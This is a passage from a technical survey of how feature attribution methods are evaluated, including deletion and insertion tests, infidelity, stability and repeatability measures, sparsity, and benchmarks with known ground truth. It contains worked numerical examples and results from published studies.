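| Occlusion with a sliding window | 0.255 | 0.107 | 0.148 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.237 | 0.062 | 0.175 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.168 | 0.104 | 0.064 |

Grad-CAM comes second on insertion and last on deletion, while integrated gradients comes fifth on insertion and first on deletion. Vandersmissen and Oramas suspect that differences in the maps' sparsity cause this reversal. Integrated gradients scatters its high scores over many separate pixels. Deleting those pixels covers the picture in specks, which quickly disrupts the network's prediction, but inserting them on a blank canvas doesn't produce anything recognisable. Grad-CAM's map is smooth, so insertion reveals a whole region at once, such as a dog's head.

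*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) supports this explanation because it varies the sharpness of the maps within a single method. A fine grid gave better deletion scores, and a coarse grid gave better insertion scores. The paper argues for deletion because it starts at the real image and its first steps stay close to it, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary canvas. This is reasonable, although the paper's own attribution method also does best on deletion.

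Taking the difference between the two scores doesn't settle the matter. In the table, insertion scores vary by up to 0.33 and deletion scores by only 0.10, so the difference mostly reflects insertion. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses this difference as its main measure of fidelity, and its attribution method searches directly for the ranking that gives the best curves. A high score then shows that the search worked, but it isn't independent evidence that the map is right, so a user would need another test for that.

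### Features that can replace each other

Deleting one feature at a time can miss features that the model uses. Suppose f = max(x₁, x₂), both inputs are 1, and 0 stands for a removed feature. Removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1 because the other is still there, but removing both lowers it to 0. Someone testing only single deletions would wrongly conclude that neither feature matters. Photographs contain many such cases, since a network may recognise a dog from either ear, for example.

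The opposite happens with min(x₁, x₂). Removing either feature lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole output, and the two effects add up to 2.

Deleting features one after another without putting them back solves part of the problem. If we add a third feature x₃ that the maximum doesn't depend on, an attribution that ranks x₁ and x₂ above x₃ gives the outputs 1, 1, 0, 0. One that ranks x₃ first or second gives 1, 1, 1, 0 and a lower AOPC. The correct ranking therefore scores higher, but only if the tester deletes at least two features, because all rankings tie after one deletion.

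### Comparing the scores with the size of the change

AOPC, deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. An attribution of (3, 2, 1) gets the same result as one of (100, 2, 1), though they imply very different effects for the first feature. Other tests check whether the scores are proportional to the features' effects on the output.

The simplest such test is called "faithfulness". The tester removes each feature i on its own, records the drop in output Δᵢ, and calculates the Pearson correlation between the drops and the scores. This test fails on the maximum above because every single deletion gives a drop of 0, and a correlation with a constant is undefined.

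Faithfulness correlation removes groups of features. The tester draws random subsets S, each with n features, and calculates

$$\text{FC}=\text{corr}_{S}\Bigl(\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j,\ \ f(x)-f(x_{\setminus S})\Bigr),$$

where φⱼ is the score of feature j and x with the subscript ∖S is the input without the features in S. For max(x₁, x₂) with an ignored third feature, let n = 2 and take the attribution (½, ½, 0).

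| Removed | Sum of scores | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₃ | ½ | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | ½ | 0 |

The correlation is a perfect 1, whereas with n = 1 it does not exist.

Sensitivity-n is a stricter property. An attribution satisfies it for a given n if, for every subset of n features, the scores add up exactly to the change in output when those features are removed. If n is the total number of features, there is only one subset and the property is additive completeness. As Gevaert and colleagues note, no attribution method satisfies sensitivity-n for all n, so in practice testers calculate the same correlation as above, usually with 100 random subsets. Apart from their names, the two tests then differ mainly in whether the tester tries several values of n.

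*Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) draws only 100 subsets per image, each containing 7,526 of the 150,528 colour values, or about 5%. Even if the scores and the drops in output were unrelated, a correlation based on 100 subsets would typically differ from zero by about 0.1, so a correlation of that size on one image can't be distinguished from chance. Gevaert and colleagues reduced the noise by removing whole segments of the picture instead of separate pixels, which gave a much clearer signal on large images.

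Correlation also fails to detect some errors. For the loan formula with the average applicant as baseline, the correct scores are (2, 3, 0), and replacing each column with its average lowers the output by those amounts. The scores (7, 8, 5) also correlate perfectly with the drops, even though they give 5 points to a column whose replacement didn't change the output.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error. Let I be a random change that the tester subtracts from the input. Infidelity is then

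$$\text{INFD}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{T}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr],$$

and lower is better. The first term is the change that the attribution predicts and the second is the change that actually occurs. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (½, ½) and gradient times input gives (1, 1). Removing x₁, x₂ or both always lowers the output by 1.

| What the tester removes | Infidelity of (½, ½) | Infidelity of (1, 1) |
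|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both together | 0 | 1 |
| Any of the three, equally often | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Each attribution is perfect under one choice of removals. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the choice determines which method wins:

| Change to the input | Explanation with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| One feature set to zero | The effect of removing that feature alone |
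| The whole input replaced by a fixed baseline | Any explanation with additive completeness |
| Random groups set to zero, with Shapley weights | The Shapley value |

(Except for the gradient, this holds after each score is multiplied by the change in its feature.) Yeh and colleagues present this as a strength, because one formula covers many known methods and can generate new ones. It also means that an infidelity score gives little information without a description of the changes made to the features.

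The formula can also mislead because it multiplies each score by the size of the change, which suits a gradient but not a score that already includes the input. For f = 2x at x = 3, removing x lowers the output by 6. The formula correctly gives 2 × 3 = 6 when the score is the gradient, but 6 × 3 = 18 when it is the integrated gradients score of 6. Yeh and colleagues say the two types of score should be compared separately and describe how to convert one into the other.

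Gevaert and colleagues multiply each attribution by the constant that minimizes its infidelity, which makes it fairer to compare methods with different scales. In the x₁x₂ example, both attributions become (⅔, ⅔), with an infidelity of 0.11. But after rescaling, the test can no longer detect scores that are all twice as large as they should be.

### Inputs unlike any in training

Deletion creates off-distribution inputs, and the ROAR experiments showed that these alone can make a network fail. They may also raise the output, as in the balloon example. This can bias comparisons between attribution methods, because the location of the holes depends on the map. The network may react quite differently to the specks left by a scattered map than to the one large hole left by a smooth map.

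The test measures a real part of the network's behaviour, which is how it responds to a damaged picture. But people usually want to know why the network classified an ordinary photograph as it did, and its response to the damage may have little to do with that.

None of the usual replacement values avoids the problem completely.

| Replacement | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour of the dataset | Simple, and the same every time | Hardly changes a pixel that was already close to average, and creates sharp borders |
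| Random colours | Destroy the information and its link to neighbouring pixels | Add fine-grained noise, and the result varies from run to run |
| Blur | Creates fewer artificial borders | May leave enough information to recognise what was there |
| Content from a generative model | Can look like a real photograph | Needs a second model, which may redraw the deleted object |

The dilemma is clearest when a generative model fills in the deleted region. If the tester deletes a dog's ear and the generative model paints a new one, the picture looks natural but again contains the evidence the tester removed. If it paints grass instead, the grass itself affects the network's output.

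The replacement value would matter even without strange inputs, because it determines what the test measures. The loan formula works equally well for any numbers. For the applicant with income 4, debt 1 and 2 years in the job, setting debt to 0 raises the score by 3, while setting it to the average, 2, lowers the score by 3. The ordering that scores best on AOPC is therefore different for each replacement value.

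| Order of deletion | AOPC, filling with 0 | AOPC, filling with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Income, years, debt | 6.25 | 2.25 |
| Debt, income, years | 2.25 | 3.25 |

Filling removed features with zeros measures a different change in the output than filling them with their averages, just as attributions with different baselines measure different changes. An attribution that uses the average as its baseline will therefore look poor in a test that fills with zeros, although neither the attribution nor the test is wrong.

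Testers can limit the damage in several ways, each with a drawback. They can stop early, as Gevaert and colleagues do, which keeps the picture closer to the original but leaves most of the ranking untested. They can delete whole segments, as a test called IROF does. This takes fewer queries, about 100 per image, but it depends on the segmentation program and may favour coarse maps. They can retrain the network on damaged pictures, as in ROAR, so that it has seen such pictures before, but the test is then of a different network. ROAD fills the holes with an average of neighbouring pixels, which needs no retraining but makes only the holes less visible.

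The easiest precaution is to repeat the test with several replacement values. This multiplies the number of queries and may produce conflicting rankings, but a conflict is useful to know about, and testing only one value would not reveal it. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter et al. (2026) make a similar point about tumour classifiers. The fill, the shape of the regions and the order of deletion can all change the outcome, so they treat such scores as complementary evidence rather than a definitive measure.

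### Do the scores agree with one another?

Since correct maps are rarely available, Tomsett and colleagues asked whether the metrics at least give consistent results. A metric must be consistent to measure the right thing well, though consistency alone doesn't show that it does. They borrowed their statistics from psychological testing, where researchers check whether different examiners rank the same candidates alike. They treated images as the examiners and attribution methods as the candidates, to check whether a metric ranks the methods alike from one image to the next.

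They trained one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 to 86% test accuracy and used all 10,000 test images. They compared the gradient's magnitude, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition, DeepSHAP and an edge detector. They measured single-pixel faithfulness on 100 randomly chosen pixels, and AOPC for up to 100 deletions. They ran AOPC twice, once deleting the most relevant pixels first and once deleting the least relevant first. In the second case the output should fall slowly, so a low AOPC is good. They replaced the pixels with either the average colour or random colours.

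To measure agreement between images, they used Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement about the ranking and Dₑ the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means that every image ranks the methods identically, and 0 means that the rankings are random. Researchers often treat 0.65 as the minimum for a reliable test.

| Metric | Average colour, with edge detector | Average colour, without it | Random colours, with edge detector | Random colours, without it |
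|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pixel faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| AOPC, most relevant first | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| AOPC, least relevant first | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

(The AOPC figures are for 100 deletions.) The highest agreement is 0.48, much of it due to the edge detector, which ranked low on most images. For the four real methods alone, agreement reached only 0.37. The averages over 10,000 images were very precise, but results differed greatly between images, so the method with the best average may well not be the best for a given image.

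The two deletion orders produced opposite rankings. With the average colour, gradient times input came first when the most relevant pixels went first, and last when the least relevant did. The edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition did best in the second test. Tomsett and colleagues found two likely reasons:

- Maps that highlight edges give low scores to large areas of even colour, such as sky. Painting these areas in the average colour removes little that the network needs, so the output hardly falls. And when the tester paints over the edges, they often remain visible with a different contrast.
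- DeepSHAP and gradient times input also give negative scores. In a map with scores of 5, 0 and −4, "least relevant first" starts with −4, the evidence against the class, and not with the pixel that made no difference. The network was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images, so removing such evidence could hardly raise its output. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, both methods beat a random ordering.

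The second problem comes from how the test treats signs, and a tester could avoid it by ranking pixels by the absolute value of their scores.

Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the metrics across images, separately for each attribution method. Single-pixel faithfulness and AOPC with the most relevant pixels first are both supposed to measure fidelity, but their correlation was between 0.00 and 0.34. Versions of AOPC that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of 0.57 to 0.77. The two deletion orders had correlations of 0.11 to 0.77. Because a high score is good in one order and bad in the other, these positive correlations mean that images that did well in one test tended to do badly in the other. This is probably because some images' classifications change easily, whichever pixels are deleted.

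Low agreement between images may mean that the metric is unreliable, but it may also mean that different methods really are better for different images, and alpha cannot distinguish between the two. Tomsett and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of the model, the attribution method and the metric are hard to separate. They also stress that they tested only one model on one task. Their results show only that such metrics can be unreliable, and they advise users to run the same checks on their own model and data.

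### Later tests of the metrics

Gevaert and colleagues repeated the analysis on eight datasets with 14 attribution methods and 13 metrics. Most metrics again correlated weakly with one another, and most ranked the methods inconsistently from image to image. Agreement was generally best on the small, simple images of MNIST and Fashion MNIST. Unlike Tomsett and colleagues, they found strong negative correlations between the two deletion orders. A low score is good in one order and a high score is good in the other, so this suggests that the two are largely redundant.

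They also found that the replacement value mattered fairly little. On ImageNet, deletion scores with different fills had correlations of 0.75 to 0.87. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) came to the opposite conclusion in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*. They scored 12 maps per image with 14 metrics, and for some fidelity metrics, including pixel flipping, the rankings under two different fills had a Kendall correlation below 0.2. At 0.2, about 26 of the 66 pairs of methods change order.

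The two findings are compatible because Gevaert and colleagues correlated scores across images, while Stassin and colleagues correlated them across methods. If some images are easy to disrupt under any fill, the correlation across images will be high even when the fill changes how the methods rank. Anyone who uses a metric to choose a method needs agreement across methods.

Three of the 12 maps in Stassin and colleagues' study were dummies that ignore the network: random noise, an edge detector and a bright spot in the middle of the picture. A sound fidelity metric should rank all three near the bottom, but no metric in the study did so consistently across two networks on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. With a ResNet-50, pixel flipping ranked the random map highly. A metric that checks whether the output rises steadily as more important pixels are added ranked the central spot best on one dataset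 and worst on another.

In 2023, Vandersmissen and Oramas reported opposite rankings for insertion and deletion. MetaQuantus, published the same year, is a framework for identifying reliable metrics when no correct map is available. Hedström and colleagues later applied the same kind of check to weight randomisation.

Agreement does not seem to have improved since. Dembinsky and colleagues found in 2025 that the field still had no consensus on which metrics to use. In the same year, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues concluded that some fidelity metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios" (quoted in Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, 2026). *DocXEval* (2026) compared metrics on models that read documents containing both text and images. Two of the metrics, apparently infidelity and a test of steady increase,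 did not correlate with any other fidelity metric.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that some tests compare attribution methods unfairly because they remove more information from the input for one method than for another, depending on how each method spreads its scores. It corrects for this by accounting for the expected loss of information.

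### Different claims about the same model

Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement is not a measurement error. A list of scores can be taken to mean that the output will change by these amounts, that the top features are necessary, or that they are enough by themselves. For a given model, one of these claims can be true and another false. Their example has three competing attributions for a model with four features that outputs 20.

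| Attribution | Infidelity, one feature removed at a time (lower is better) | Loss when only the top two remain (lower is better) | Loss when the top two are removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution does best on one test. The first exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but when only its top two features are kept, the model outputs just 1. In research on text, the last two columns are known as sufficiency and comprehensiveness. All three tests work correctly here, and removing a feature never raises the model's output, so strange behaviour does not explain the conflicting results.

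This argument explains why insertion and deletion can disagree, but it does not account for every bad result. A random map contains no information about the model, so a metric that ranks it above real methods is failing. The argument also does not explain why the same metric should rank the same methods differently when the tester paints the deleted pixels white instead of black, unless the user has a reason to care about one of the colours.

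The setting sometimes justifies the choice of replacement value. American lenders who refuse credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure for choosing those reasons proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved reference applicant's score among groups of related columns, then names the groups with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues show that this is equivalent to choosing the reasons with the best faithfulness correlation, if the groups of deleted columns are suitably weighted by size. The official guidance gives two example comparisons, one with applicants at or just above the passing score and one with all applicants. Either would be a defensible source of replacement values for a deletion test of the stated reasons, but an applicant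 with zeros in every column would be hard to justify.

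## Stability, repeatability and size of the explanation

Deletion tests compare an explanation with the model's output. Other tests mainly examine the explanation itself: whether it stays similar when the input changes slightly, whether a second run gives the same scores, and how many features receive credit. Dembinsky and colleagues list these goals as continuity, consistency and parsimony, separately from fidelity, since a method can do well on all three and still misrepresent the model.

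### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that similar inputs should have similar explanations, since an explanation that holds only at a single point tells a user little about the model. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio of the change in the explanation φ to the change in the input, within a distance ε:

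$$L(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\frac{\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}.$$

Yeh and colleagues leave out the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the explanation within a distance r:

$$\text{SENS}(x)=\max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert\phi(x')-\phi(x)\rVert.$$

The table gives both for two functions from earlier sections, with ε and r equal to 0.1.

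| Function and attribution | Lipschitz estimate | Max-sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Loan formula, coefficient | 0 | 0 |
| Loan formula, coefficient × value | 3 | 0.3 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), gradient at x = 1.01 | 100 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), gradient at x = 1.001 | 1,000 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), integrated gradients at x = 1.01, baseline 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

In the second row, changing debt by 0.1 changes its score by 0.3, so the ratio is 0.3/0.1 = 3. In the third, the gradient jumps from 0 to 1 just below x = 1, only 0.01 from the input, so the ratio is 1/0.01 = 100. This ratio grows without limit as the input approaches 1. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite in such cases. They estimate it from randomly chosen neighbours, which can miss the worst one, so the estimate may be too low.

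Both attributions of the loan formula are correct, so the difference between 0 and 3 is no reason to prefer the first. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept that no value is ideal and use the estimate only to compare methods. LIME and SHAP were stable on a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring points on a small neural network. On MNIST, slight changes to the input affected every method, LIME most. A nearly invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff lowered the network's probability only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the gradient map looked completely different.

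Smoothing can make explanations more stable. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME, the Lipschitz ratio is at most the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For the function in the table, a σ of 0.1 limits the ratio to 5. Smoothing can also improve fidelity. When Yeh and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the gradient on MNIST, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84.

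### When the explanation ought to change

A map that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible score, but explains nothing. On ImageNet, the attribution that Yeh and colleagues built to minimise infidelity had the lowest infidelity of those they compared (0.04) but also the highest max-sensitivity (1.33). When Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomised an Inception network from the top down, the max-sensitivity of integrated gradients rose from 0.29 for the trained network to a peak of 0.45, then fell to 0.32 for the fully random one. A stability score can therefore be similar whether or not the network has learned anything.

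An unstable model should have unstable explanations. The gradient's jump in the table is correct, because the function levels off at 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola discuss a classifier that relies on the object and, for some pictures, on background noise as well. They think an explanation for debugging should probably include the noise, whereas one meant to teach people about the objects should leave it out. The second kind of explanation is more stable than the model, so it doesn't describe everything the model does.

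Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, correct for the model's own instability. They compare an input only with neighbours that the model assigns to the same class, and calculate

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{\left\lVert\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\rVert}{\max\bigl(D(x,x'),\,\varepsilon_{\min}\bigr)}.$$

The numerator is the relative change in each score, so methods with different scales can be compared. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. The three versions differ in D, and in all three a higher value means less stability.

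| Version | What D measures | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Relative change in the input | Inputs, predicted classes and explanations |
| Relative representation stability | Relative change in a hidden layer's activations | The network's internals |
| Relative output stability | Change in the class scores, before conversion to probabilities | The class scores |

Suppose both features of an input change by 1%, and the attribution goes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). Each score has changed by 20%, so the numerator is 0.28. The relative change in the input is 0.014, which gives a relative input stability of 20 regardless of how much the model's output changed. Relative output stability is 28 if the output changed by 0.01, but 0.28 if it changed by 1.

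However, a model's behaviour can change while its output stays the same. For max(x₁, x₂), moving from (1.01, 1.00) to (1.00, 1.01) leaves the output at 1.01, while the gradient correctly changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1). Dividing the change in the gradient by the change in output makes the explanation look extremely unstable. A network might compute the maximum as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), in which case the hidden unit's activation falls from 0.01 to 0, a change of 100%. Only the version of the measure that uses hidden activations would detect this change.

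The numerator has weaknesses too. It is undefined when an attribution score is zero, as many of LIME's are, and it gives more weight to a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 than to a rise from 0.5 to 0.6. The constant map still gets a perfect score in all three versions.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six methods and a random control on three tabular datasets, using 100 test points and 50 neighbours for each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best when they divided the change in the explanation by the change in the hidden layer or the output, with an average lead of 12.7%. A good stability score on ordinary data doesn't rule out misleading explanations, because people can build models and inputs that produce them.

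### A shift that the model cancels

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, use a larger change that makes no difference to the model. They add a constant m to every input and adjust the biases of the network's first layer to cancel it. If a first-layer unit computes w · x + b, its new bias is b − w · m, and

$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b.$$

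Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the two networks give identical outputs for corresponding inputs. Kindermans and colleagues argue that the attributions should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

An image has two pixels, with black as 0 and white as 1, and a model computes 2x₁ + x₂. Subtracting 1 from every pixel makes black −1 and white 0, and a second model adds a bias of 3 to offset the shift. The image (1, 0) becomes (0, −1), and both models output 2.

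| Method | Original model | Shifted model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | (2, 0) | (0, −1) |

Kindermans and colleagues ran this test on MNIST with a three-layer perceptron that was 98.3% accurate, and found the same pattern. The gradient, guided backpropagation and PatternNet passed, while gradient times input and LRP failed. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a black baseline. SmoothGrad had the same result as the method whose maps it averaged.

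The result depends on the baseline because integrated gradients uses the difference between the input and the baseline. If both shift by the same amount, the difference stays the same. In the shifted encoding, a baseline of zeros is a white image, so the scores are relative to a different image. Kindermans and colleagues then added a chequered pattern instead of a uniform value, and the black baseline failed as well, because they had defined black as a uniform image with the lowest pixel value. That no longer matched the original black image plus the pattern.

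Integrated gradients would pass even this version if the tester added the pattern to the baseline too, so its failure comes from how the user specifies the baseline, not from the formula. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule are harder to defend because they always use zero as the reference. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data beforehand can undo a known shift, but they do not regard this as a general solution.

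Although the test concerns inputs, it is a model-specific check, because the tester has to edit the biases in the first layer. Someone who can only query the model could get the same function by subtracting the constant before each query. Passing the test is weak evidence for a method, since guided backpropagation passes even though it largely ignores the upper layers. Its map depends on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither.

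### Explaining the same input twice

The gradient gives the same map every time, but LIME and KernelSHAP can give different scores for the same model and input from one run to the next. LIME fits its linear model to randomly altered copies of the input, and each run draws new copies. KernelSHAP finds Shapley values by regression over subsets of features. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, so it fits the regression to a random sample of them.

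In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. Each run used 1,000 altered copies of the case and selected five features. Only three features appeared in every run. They measured the agreement between two selections A and B with the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|. If one run selects income, debt and age and another selects income, debt and years in the job, the index is 2/4 = 0.5.

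Their method, S-LIME, adds copies until a statistical test shows that the next feature to be selected is clearly ahead of the second-best candidate. The table shows the average index over 20 runs for the breast cancer case and for a recurrent network's prediction of one patient's sepsis risk from 600 values.

| Number of top features | Cancer, LIME | Cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
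|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 |

In the cancer case, LIME always found the same top two features but not always in the same order, so the index is lower for the top feature alone than for the top two. S-LIME needed up to 10,000 copies in this case and up to 100,000 for the sepsis patient. It also needs a limit on the number of copies, because if two features matter equally, adding more copies will never clearly rank one above the other.

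Other measures of repeatability use more of the information in the scores:

- Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, use one index for whether the runs select the same features, and another, based on confidence intervals, for whether their coefficients agree.
- *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) averages the Spearman correlation over all pairs of runs, which suits images because every run scores the same regions.
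- Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, run each method 50 times and check how far the scores of different features overlap. They then report the largest k for which the top k features are clearly separated. SHAP usually did better than LIME on their four tabular datasets.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) found that nearly all of KernelSHAP's error comes from random variation and that its variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve the standard deviation. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard deviation is below 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If 1,000 samples give a standard deviation of 0.02 and a gap of 0.5, the ratio is 4%, so KernelSHAP needs about 16,000 samples, 16 times as many. Pairing each sampled subset with its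 complement made the method about nine times faster on average. *shapr* (2025), a software package for R and Python, uses a similar stopping rule.

Variation between runs can also distort other tests. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain a random forest's income predictions for 120 people, then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. Patel first reran both methods on the unchanged data to measure how much their explanations varied between runs. The median rank correlation between runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. Replacing the ages changed KernelSHAP's score for age by more than the variation between runs in all six versions of the experiment, but changed LIME's by more than that in only two.

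Stability tests need the same control, especially because the Lipschitz estimate divides by a small distance. If two runs on the same input typically differ by 0.002, comparing neighbours 0.001 apart gives a ratio of about 2 even when the model treats them identically. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe no such control, so part of the instability they found in LIME and SHAP may be variation between runs. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but only hides the uncertainty.

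### Few features or many

People can read a short list of important features more easily than a long one. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) measures complexity by the entropy of each feature's share of the total:

$$p_i=\frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\qquad H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Entropy is 0 when one feature has all the credit and highest when all features have equal shares. (The entropy that Hedström and colleagues compare before and after randomisation is a different quantity, based on a histogram of the scores.) *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) uses the Gini index, better known as a measure of income inequality:

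$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\bigl||\phi_i|-|\phi_j|\bigr|}{2n\sum_i|\phi_i|}.$$

It is 0 when all features have equal shares and approaches 1 when one feature out of many has all the credit, so a higher value means a sparser explanation. The three attributions for the loan applicant differ on both measures.

| Attribution | Scores | Entropy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient | (2, −3, 1) | 1.01 | 0.22 |
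| Coefficient × value | (8, −3, 2) | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Coefficient × (value − average) | (2, 3, 0) | 0.67 | 0.40 |

All three are correct, and the last is the simplest only because this applicant has spent an average time in the job. A wrong attribution of (1, 0, 0) would be simpler than all of them. Lower entropy is better only among explanations of similar fidelity, and if a model really uses every feature, a sparse explanation leaves some of them out. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) uses the Gini index in training to reward the model for relying on fewer features, so that a sparse explanation can also be correct.

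Neither measure depends on where the features are. Fifty bright pixels score the same whether they form a dog's ear or lie scattered over the picture, although the ear is much easier to recognise. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy may not match what people find complex. It also describes effective complexity, the smallest number of important features a tester must keep to hold the model's expected loss within a chosen limit. Computing it requires querying the model. An attribution that ranks useless features first will need a longer list, so effective complexity partly measures fidelity as well as size.

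## Tests where the right answer is known

A short, stable list of scores may still assign importance to the wrong features, and for an ordinary network nobody knows the correct list. A tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance which features the model will use.

| Approach | What the tester needs | How the tester knows which features the model uses |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a cue, such as a watermark, in real data | The training data and the means to train a model | Add or remove the cue and watch the predictions, or make the labels unpredictable without it |
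| Generate the data | A program that draws the data, and a model trained on them | Derive the best possible model mathematically and compare |
| Set the model's weights by hand | No data or model from anyone else | The tester wrote the calculation |

These approaches test the attribution method on a substitute model, so none of them needs access to the model a user wants to explain. The last column is the hard part, because a trained network may ignore a cue that predicts the label perfectly, and a map that does not highlight the cue is then correct.

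### One picture, two networks

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) pasted cut-out objects onto photographs of scenes to make a dataset called BAM. It has 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, and ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They trained one ResNet-50 to classify the object and another to classify the scene, then removed either the object or the scene from the test pictures.

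| Test pictures | Accuracy of the object network | Accuracy of the scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on plain grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy, so the object is essential to the object network but not to the scene network. A method's contrast score is its average attribution inside the object's outline for the object network, minus that average for the scene network. A method that gives a dog 0.6 for the object network and 0.2 for the scene network scores 0.4. An edge detector scores 0 because its output is the same for both networks.

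Grad-CAM had the highest contrast of the methods that score pixels, followed by SmoothGrad. TCAV, which scores user-named concepts such as "dog", did slightly better than either. Yang and Kim also checked how often the pasted object scored lower in the scene network's map than the piece of scene it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure, but the gradient had low contrast, so the ranking of methods depends on which mistake a user most wants to avoid.

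Yang and Kim also tried to vary the object's importance gradually, by training ten scene networks with a dog in one, two or up to all ten of the scene classes. A dog helps a network recognize bamboo forests if it appears only there, but becomes less useful as it appears in more classes. When they removed the dog from bamboo forests, accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points for the networks with dogs in one to six classes, and by two points at most for the others. This looks more like a single step than the general decline they describe, so the experiment mostly separates two levels of importance.

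Another test works on any network whose gradients are available. Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's output was almost the same with and without it. All methods except Grad-CAM and the gradient gave this dog much higher scores than the scene behind it in over 80% of pictures. Yang and Kim count these scores as errors, but they may not be. The adjusted dog hides part of the scene, and the output may have stayed the same because the network uses the dog's pixels as evidence that makes up for what they hide.

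### Labels that only the cue can predict

Removing part of a picture also produces inputs unlike the training data, and the silhouette left behind may reveal what was removed. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, avoid both problems by changing the labels. They took photographs of two similar bird species and replaced the true labels with random ones. They then altered only the pictures with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. Nothing about the birds predicts the new labels, so a network that is nearly always right must be using the alteration.

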